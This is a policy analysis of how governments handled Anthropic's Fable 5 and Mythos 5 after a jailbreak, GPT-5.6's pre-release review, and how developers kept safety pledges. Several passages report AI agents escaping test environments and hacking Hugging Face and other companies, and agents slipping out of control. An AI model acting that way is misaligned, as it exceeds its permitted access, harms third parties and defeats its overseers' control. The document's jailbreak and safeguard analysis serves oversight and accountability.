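Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. The White House official described "begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to pull the model within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said the exchange had created a lack of trust.

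Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The company couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that he had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The two reports are compatible if Lutnick named a danger without giving the facts behind it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted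 that an Anthropic customer had already gone to court, arguing that the law doesn't allow such an order.

A month later Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee. He testified that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belonged to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that they didn't need to.

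### The argument over the withdrawal

The government had a serious security case. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities, and another company had bypassed some of them within three days. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened, perhaps in a few weeks. A delay of a few weeks does limited harm, but nobody can undo a serious intrusion into a hospital or a power grid.

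The FDA, too, may treat an isolated report as grounds for doubt, so it is not strange to pause a product because of a single report.

More than 80 security executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, nevertheless signed an open letter on 14 June asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. They warned that the restrictions could weaken defenders while adversaries kept advancing, DIGIT reported. Taking the model away therefore carried a security risk too. The signers understand that trade-off better than most people, though it is unclear how many had seen Amazon's report.

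Anthropic objected to the standard, arguing that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, developers could hardly release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Both positions depend on what the jailbreak let users do. If weaker models on sale to the public could do the same things, withdrawing Fable 5 protected almost nobody. If the jailbreak gave anyone with an account the abilities of Mythos 5, even a disruptive recall was probably justified.

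Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one model and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. They also asked what criteria would restore access and who would decide, and requested an answer by 26 June.

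### The return in two steps

On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 go back to a limited group. In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, he wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. He added that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that an annex listed the approved organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

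Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because officials were relying on who would use it rather than on how hard it was to misuse. They could check a list of its users name by name. They could not vet Fable 5's users this way, because anyone could sign up.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His letter, which Reuters saw and DW reported, listed Anthropic's commitments to proactively detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. On X, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models and wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances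 had persuaded officials.

If the first decision was sound, something must have changed to justify the second. Anthropic had built a new safeguard, CAISI had tested it, and the company had made promises. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, had also taken over much of the negotiating, and that chief executive Dario Amodei's hands-off role helped to reduce friction.

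Government systems may also have become safer. The June order gave agencies until 2 July to prioritise their cyber defences, and an official had named that work as the condition for unlocking the models. If that work was the reason for the clearances, neither Anthropic's tests nor its promises decided the matter. But press accounts of the later letters mention only progress with Anthropic.

### What the tests could show

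Anthropic's main new evidence was a classifier that it trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the specific technique now failed in over 99% of cases.

The result is strong evidence that Anthropic fixed this particular vulnerability, because the technique would have kept succeeding if the repair hadn't worked. It provides almost no evidence that Fable 5 is hard to jailbreak in general, since a company can train a classifier to stop one known technique whether its other safeguards are good or bad.

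A 99% block rate can also sound safer than it is. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the unblocked responses may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure therefore depends on Anthropic's judgement about which of these responses are harmless. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which should make repeated attempts easier to spot.

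After the repair, the classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not publish how often these false alarms occur.

The company's comparison with weaker models addresses how much harm the jailbreak added, which is a different question. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

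This is fairly strong evidence that Amazon's demonstration was not dangerous in itself, but weaker evidence that the technique was not dangerous. If Amazon's researchers had tried it only on easy targets, less capable models would match the results even if the jailbreak could do much more. A better test would apply the technique to tasks that only Mythos 5 can manage. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but did not describe such a test.

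The comparison can't easily explain the government's change of mind either. Anthropic made the argument publicly on the night of the withdrawal, but the controls still lasted 18 days. Officials may have accepted it after checking it, but none has said so publicly.

CAISI's testing ought to count most, because the centre doesn't profit from Fable 5. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Taken literally, this praise includes the old safeguards, which Amazon had bypassed, so it would have supported leaving Fable 5 on the market on 12 June as much as bringing it back on 30 June.

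The verdict also comes from the company it favours. NIST's public list of the centre's news has no item on Fable 5, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6. The centre still published assessments of other models after officials reportedly told it to stop in June. CAISI (2026) released a detailed assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which it completed on 8 July. Later that month, it and its British counterpart published their findings on another Chinese model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

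The centre's remit also includes American models. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He supported the NSA's role in testing but argued that publishing findings helps the whole field.

CAISI may not be free to publish even a good result, so its silence on Fable 5 is not a sign of a bad one. Anthropic probably didn't invent the verdict, because Lutnick's department knew what its testers had found and could have put the controls back the next day. But "extraordinarily strong" is not a measurement, and outsiders don't know how long CAISI tested, what it attacked or which attacks succeeded. Within weeks, the law firm Spencer Fane was telling clients in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that CAISI had "independently tested the safeguards" and agreed they were extraordinarily strong, though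 the centre had not announced this itself.

### What Anthropic promised

Alongside the three commitments in Lutnick's letter, Anthropic published four of its own. It promised to give the government early access to new models, quickly share information about jailbreaks and misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. The two lists overlap. Some breaches would be much easier for officials to notice than others.

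| Promise | Where it appears | How officials would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to major new models and their safeguards | Anthropic's list | Immediately, when a model came out that they hadn't been offered |
| Reporting malicious activity and significant jailbreaks | Both | Mostly if a victim or another company told them first |
| Detecting and addressing security risks | Lutnick's letter | After something went wrong, though a failure wouldn't prove a lack of effort |
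| Staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic's list | They would know what they received, but Anthropic named no amount |
| Work on protocols and standards | Both | Hard to say, unless the company stopped cooperating altogether |

These promises are about what Anthropic would do after 30 June, so their value depends on how credible they are. None of them is evidence that Fable 5 was safe on that date.

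The possible loss is large. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. After June, the threat of the government switching off its models was credible, and Bove pointed out that this risk could hinder the sale.

The promise of early access is credible because officials would almost certainly detect a breach, and a developer would gain much less from skipping a month of testing than it would lose from another withdrawal.

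The promise to report misuse is much weaker, because Anthropic sees how people use its models and the government mostly doesn't. The company promised to notify officials "quickly" of "significant" jailbreaks, without setting a deadline or defining "significant". The threat of export controls discourages Anthropic from concealing misuse, but it also makes concealment more tempting. A report from Amazon led to Fable 5's removal from the market, so Anthropic has reason to fear that an honest report of its own would do the same.

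A more precise scale of severity could reduce that fear. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first criterion. If officials adopted such a scale in advance, a company could report a minor jailbreak without risking its whole product. The scale is still a draft, written by companies whose own models it would be used to assess, and it doesn't bind the government.

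### What the letter and the remark imply

Lutnick ended his letter of 30 June by warning that the department may reconsider and reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (quoted by Spencer Fane).

The second half of the warning makes access to Fable 5 depend on its maker's conduct, which shows that the regulator did not rely on test results alone. It would have had no reason to set this condition if it considered the model safe whatever its maker did. A sensible argument for the condition is that no test before release can cover the jailbreaks that people find later.

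The first half, "should circumstances change," is harder to defend because it lets the department withdraw the models even if Anthropic has kept every promise. That weakens Anthropic's incentive to keep its promises, just as the risk of being wrongly accused of breaking them would.

Spencer Fane observed that the letter has no criteria for reimposing controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are also undisclosed, so customers and rival developers can't tell whether Anthropic is complying or what would count as a breach.

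In a September interview, published in Axios' *Lutnick*, a reporter asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he replied. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side."

"They've done what we asked" might mean that Anthropic had kept its commitments for two months. That would be modest evidence that it would continue to keep them, at least where officials could have noticed a breach. "Back on the right side" describes a relationship. Axios reported the remark as part of a wider political reconciliation, in which Brown publicly praised one of President Trump's posts about data centres. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models.

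The September remark matches an official's complaint about a "lack of trust" at the time of the withdrawal, though it can't prove what standard officials applied in June. Trust is relevant when judging a promise, because a promise is more credible from a company with a good record. But it can't replace a test of the model. If it did, two developers with identical safeguards could get different decisions because one had a better relationship with the commerce secretary.

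### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI's case began when two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure it had adequate safeguards. Lutnick reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

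OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July.

A White House official disputed the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official's account is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement a week earlier that his department had worked to "approve" Fable 5. If officials never approved GPT-5.6, they never had to find that it was safe enough, so there is no finding for anyone to examine.

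The order of events was better for GPT-5.6 than for Anthropic's model. Officials raised their concerns before the public had GPT-5.6, so customers didn't lose a product they were already using, and CAISI had time to test further. The clearance also seems to have relied less on promises. The public record contains no list of commitments from OpenAI comparable to Anthropic's, and no letter from officials threatening to reimpose controls.

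Outsiders can't tell what the testing of GPT-5.6 found. They know that CAISI tested the model and that OpenAI then released it, whereas for Fable 5 they have at least a block rate, a comparison with named models and a second-hand verdict. The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 probably provided little evidence about misuse, because the government-approved partners were the people least likely to attempt it.

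Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that some of its models had hacked three companies during security tests. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) described both incidents. In OpenAI's case, nobody had told the models to attack. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests offers little protection when the user hasn't made one, so a clearance based only on protection against jailbreaks would not address this danger.

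### The framework that outsiders can't read

Officials completed the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. On 4 August they discussed it at the White House with leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

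Only part of the secrecy comes from Trump's order, which classified the tests and let officials share the threshold for covered models as they saw fit. The order did not classify the framework, but the White House chose not to publish it. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

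Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Closed-source models are those whose developers don't release the underlying files. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that the reviews would resemble those already under way. If so, CAISI's handling of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 is a rough guide to the rest of the framework.

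The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, as equal in hacking ability to a Claude model from four months earlier. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so checking it beforehand is more important. But a voluntary American process has little influence over Chinese developers, who make many of these models.

Little is public about how officials have cleared later models. Research & Development World reported that Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and worked with the government on a programme that gives selected American life-science organisations access to Mythos. This shows continuing cooperation, but not what requirements either model had to meet.

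Publishing the tests could let developers train their models to pass them and show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about most. These are good reasons to classify the tests, but they don't obviously apply to the rules about who decides, how long the decision takes and what a company can do if it disagrees.

In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and three other senators asked mostly about such rules. They asked for the criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a flaw that a developer can repair or a capability that is too dangerous. They also asked how officials would treat developers with comparable models consistently, and what chance a company would have to present technical evidence. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex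 if necessary.

Critics call the result licensing without rules. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) of a willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly" take the best American models away from foreign users. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argued that such closed decisions are hard to contest. Kessler's testimony gave these critics some support. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's pathway.

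That threat probably makes developers cooperate with testing, and officials learn more about a model when they receive it early. But a developer that doesn't know the criteria has to guess what will satisfy officials. It may improve its safeguards, offer more promises, or send a different executive to Washington. Published criteria would give it a reason to concentrate on the safeguards.

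## Promises to governments: voluntary pledges and written undertakings

Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department in June 2026 were an undertaking, a commitment that a company gives to one regulator in return for permission. A pledge is a commitment to the public, or to many governments at once, made without receiving any particular permission in return. The difference matters most after a breach, because a regulator can withdraw the permission it gave for an undertaking, but nobody in particular is responsible for responding to a broken pledge.

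Since 2023, AI developers have made both voluntary pledges and written undertakings to governments. The record of how well they kept them is incomplete, mainly because those governments rarely arranged for anyone to check.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, to report publicly on what their models can do, and to protect their model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring.

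Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each question, a company got one point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked, and zero otherwise.

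The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple scored lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which three of the 30 questions covered. The average score was 17%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all the points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

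These figures don't give the share of promises that the companies kept. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has a good reason not to describe it, so a zero on model weights is weak evidence of poor security. The scores could also be too high, since Wang and colleagues took the companies' documents as proof and nobody inspected the companies. A high score doesn't mean that the pledge achieved much, because a large developer would probably have tested its models anyway.

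The wording of the pledge caused some of this trouble. In one commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to think of anything a company could do that would clearly break it. The scope is also odd, because the September 2023 version covers only models more powerful than the company's own best one. On a strict reading, the pledge does not cover a new model that is slightly weaker than the company's best, however dangerous both are.

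### Seoul's deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that outsiders could check more easily. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a company won't accept, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model comes close to posing one. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

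Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. xAI produced only a draft, said it would revise it within three months, and missed that deadline too. Several other signatories had published nothing when the Paris summit opened.

The deadline had made a breach almost certain to be noticed, but the companies that missed it lost very little. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on the companies' safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, away from the summit.

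Publishing a framework also doesn't show that the company follows it, and companies have disputed even simple questions such as when a safety report is due. Google let the public use its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the model card, a summary of its safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the report wasn't due yet because the first version was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google said it had kept them.

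The argument was largely about what counts as a release. A company that can decide whether to call something a release can also decide when its duty begins. A safety report that arrives three weeks after a model reaches the public can't help officials decide whether to allow the release, though it might help them decide whether to withdraw the model.

### What the Paris Call leaves open

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, which President Macron's office released on 9 November 2026, refers to "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" on incident reporting and verification. It sets no deadlines, and in that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, whose deadlines allowed outsiders to identify who was late.

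It is unclear exactly who signed the Paris Declaration, because published lists differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussion.

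The developers' main promise about outside testing has an unusual number of loopholes. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that never allows outside testing could argue that this is its existing practice. The text has no provisions on who decides what is appropriate, who counts as independent, or what happens if evaluators find something alarming.

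On incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Their commitment to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards is worded much more firmly, but it covers only standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so it adds little in a country that has none. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought it lacked force.

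The developers' best promise is their commitment to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", because a government could ask for a demonstration and time it. The promise also covers unreleased models, the kind involved in the incidents of July 2026. It can't cover copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### ChatGPT's return to Italy

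A written undertaking should work better than a voluntary pledge because it is made to a single regulator that can withhold something the company wants. Italy's dealings with OpenAI are the longest test of this so far.

ChatGPT suffered a data breach on 20 March 2023. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI switched the service off there. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that later heard the case, OpenAI then supplied information and said it was willing to cooperate, and on 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered a list of measures.

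OpenAI made some of the changes before the service came back at the end of April. ThePrint mentions one about users' right to stop the company from training its models on their data. Officials could check a change like that by opening the website. Other measures were due only after the service returned. OpenAI had until 15 May to run a campaign in all the main Italian media about how ChatGPT used people's data, and until the end of September to introduce a proper system for checking users' ages.

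The Garante let ChatGPT return before the later measures were in place, which gave up its best means of enforcing them. It could have banned the service again, but by then it would have been taking away something many Italians used.

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and decided that November to fine OpenAI €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the regulator's finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users. The regulator also accused OpenAI of failing to report the data breach, having no system to check ages, and never carrying out the media campaign. About 18 months after the original deadline for that campaign, it ordered a new six-month one on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

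The fine was large compared with what OpenAI could have gained. The company complained that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period. A company that expects a penalty of that size should find it cheaper to pay for a media campaign.

But in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million, which is much like collateral. A year later the court annulled the fine and released the guarantee.

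The reason was jurisdiction, not ChatGPT's conduct. Under European data protection law, a company with a base in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator, even about its conduct in other states. The Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Italian proceedings began and nine months before the fine. The court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland at that point. The court therefore didn't consider OpenAI's other objections, including its defence on the media campaign.

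Nearly three years after ChatGPT returned to Italy, the court had still not decided whether OpenAI did what the Garante had required. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the court's ruling, said the ruling "overturns the substance" of the Garante's decision, but the written judgment doesn't support that.

OpenAI had founded the Irish subsidiary six days before the ban, so it is very unlikely to have done so to escape the fine. If anything, that makes the case more worrying, because it shows that a regulator can lose jurisdiction over a company through an ordinary business decision. No one can then enforce the undertaking unless the new regulator chooses to.

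### Grok's return to South-East Asia

In early January 2026, people used the image feature of Grok, xAI's chatbot built into the social network X, to "undress" photographs of real women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it the next day. By then xAI had limited image generation to paying users, but regulators in both countries found the controls inadequate, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). The Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January.

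According to the Lowy Institute, the governments at first signalled that they would restore access only once xAI and X had demonstrated that they complied with local law. They later accepted something closer to a promise.

The Philippines was the first country to decide to lift its ban on Grok. The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (2026) reported on 21 January, less than a week after the ban, that the government would restore access because xAI had agreed to remove the deepfake and pornography features for the local market. The headline refers to changes, but the article describes an agreement to make them. Officials said they would monitor the app after access was restored.

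Malaysian officials met representatives of X that same day to hear their commitments and lifted the block two days later. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) says X had "agreed to implement safety measures", while Marketing-Interactive says Malaysia acted after confirming that the measures were in place. Two days is long enough for a basic check, but neither account describes one. Daily Tribune's *Malaysia lifts Grok ban* (2026), a Philippine report, asked whether officials in Manila would verify that the promised safeguards existed.

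Indonesia waited until 1 February. MARKETECH APAC reported that X had sent the communications minister a letter promising stronger technical protections, limits on some features, better enforcement of its policies and a procedure for responding to incidents. None of these four commitments specifies what Grok would refuse to do. AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) quotes an official saying access was returning "conditionally". The ministry planned to verify the measures continuously once service resumed and threatened to reimpose the ban if it found violations.

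Officials could easily have checked beforehand. A few of them could have photographed themselves, uploaded the pictures from a local connection and asked Grok in a hundred different ways to undress them. If the safeguards failed independently in 5% of attempts, a hundred attempts would expose a failure more than 99% of the time. Unlike CAISI's tests of hacking skills, this takes no special expertise and could be finished in a day. Images of children would be much harder to test lawfully, but a tool that undresses adults on request is already in breach.

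X's best-known promise also had a gap that a local test would miss. NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X's AI Chatbot Grok* reports X's announcement on 14 January that it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing in countries where this is illegal. Because the block depends on the user's location, somebody in a country without such a law could still make an image like this of a woman in Jakarta, and people in Indonesia could presumably see it.

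None of the three governments seems to have published results from tests done after Grok's return, so outsiders can't tell whether officials monitored it and found no problems or didn't monitor it closely.

The South-East Asian governments had an advantage over Italy because they could impose their penalty quickly. Indonesia could block Grok again in a day, without an 18-month investigation or a dispute over jurisdiction. X had just seen it happen, so the threat was credible. But the governments had no reliable way to notice a breach before the victims did.

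### Making a published framework binding

California and New York have tried to address the weakness of pledges through legislation. Both make developers legally answerable for following their safety frameworks, the documents that companies promised in Seoul, though neither state sets how safe a model has to be.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) summarises it as requiring large AI companies to report safety standards and catastrophic risks. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) explains that a large developer must publish and follow its own plan for preventing catastrophes, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The developer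 also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following the plan. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

That is a small sum for a company like OpenAI. A few such penalties might cost less than a week's delay to an important model, so the embarrassment of a public finding probably matters more than the money.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, works much the same way. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet enforceable. Before Hochul signed the bill, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened California's law.

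The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its hacking risk "high", the first time it had given a model that rating for hacking. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards designed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

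OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model with high hacking risk could also work on its own for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks without help. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute measures.

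The case exposes a problem with the law's design, whoever is right about the wording. The developer writes the framework it must follow, and if it can also decide what the framework means on the day of a release, it is bound to very little. A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to write a vaguer framework next time. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the legal minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

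The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known to have followed.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on different, experimental models, so the attack doesn't prove the Midas Project's allegation. But it makes how OpenAI judges its models' ability to act independently seem more important than it did in February. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply to the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considered the narrower scope a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

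California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could use other laws. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena for OpenAI's records at the end of September, and he sued on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

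Much of the complaint is about assurances. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while for weeks it ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

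If the suit succeeds, a developer could face penalties for a reassuring statement to the public even where no AI law covers the subject. That would make such statements more credible, but it might also lead companies to say less about their safety practices, leaving outsiders worse informed.

Bonta also had an undertaking from OpenAI. In 2025 he and other officials cleared the company's restructuring, and in return OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico story, says these commitments included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. An official can easily confirm that the committee exists, but would find it much harder to learn whether it would ever stop a profitable experiment. The agreement evidently didn't prevent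 the attack on Hugging Face.

### A guarantee that no developer could prove

Officials sometimes ask for promises that would be worthless. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about the three companies that Anthropic's models had hacked during security tests. They asked whether Anthropic would commit to "the necessary guardrails to guarantee an incident like this does not happen again" (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

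They had good reason to ask. The tests had run at an outside evaluator, Irregular, where a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet although their instructions stated that they had no access. The first incident happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in July, when it reviewed its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.

Nothing could show in advance that Anthropic would keep such a guarantee. A new incident would show that the company had broken it, but if the incident went unnoticed, as the April one did for about three months, the company would appear to have kept it.

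No number of test runs without an incident can prove that the risk is zero, and showing even a large reduction takes many runs. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, about one in 47,000. To be 95% confident that its repairs had made incidents ten times rarer, it would need about 1.4 million runs without a single incident. This calculation makes the generous assumption that the runs are all comparable and independent.

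Asking for a guarantee could even favour careless companies. A careful developer may refuse because it knows that it can't promise perfection, while a careless one may agree. If half of developers are careful, and 20% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones would give the guarantee, then only a quarter of those who gave it would be careful. Officials would therefore have reason to trust a company less for agreeing.

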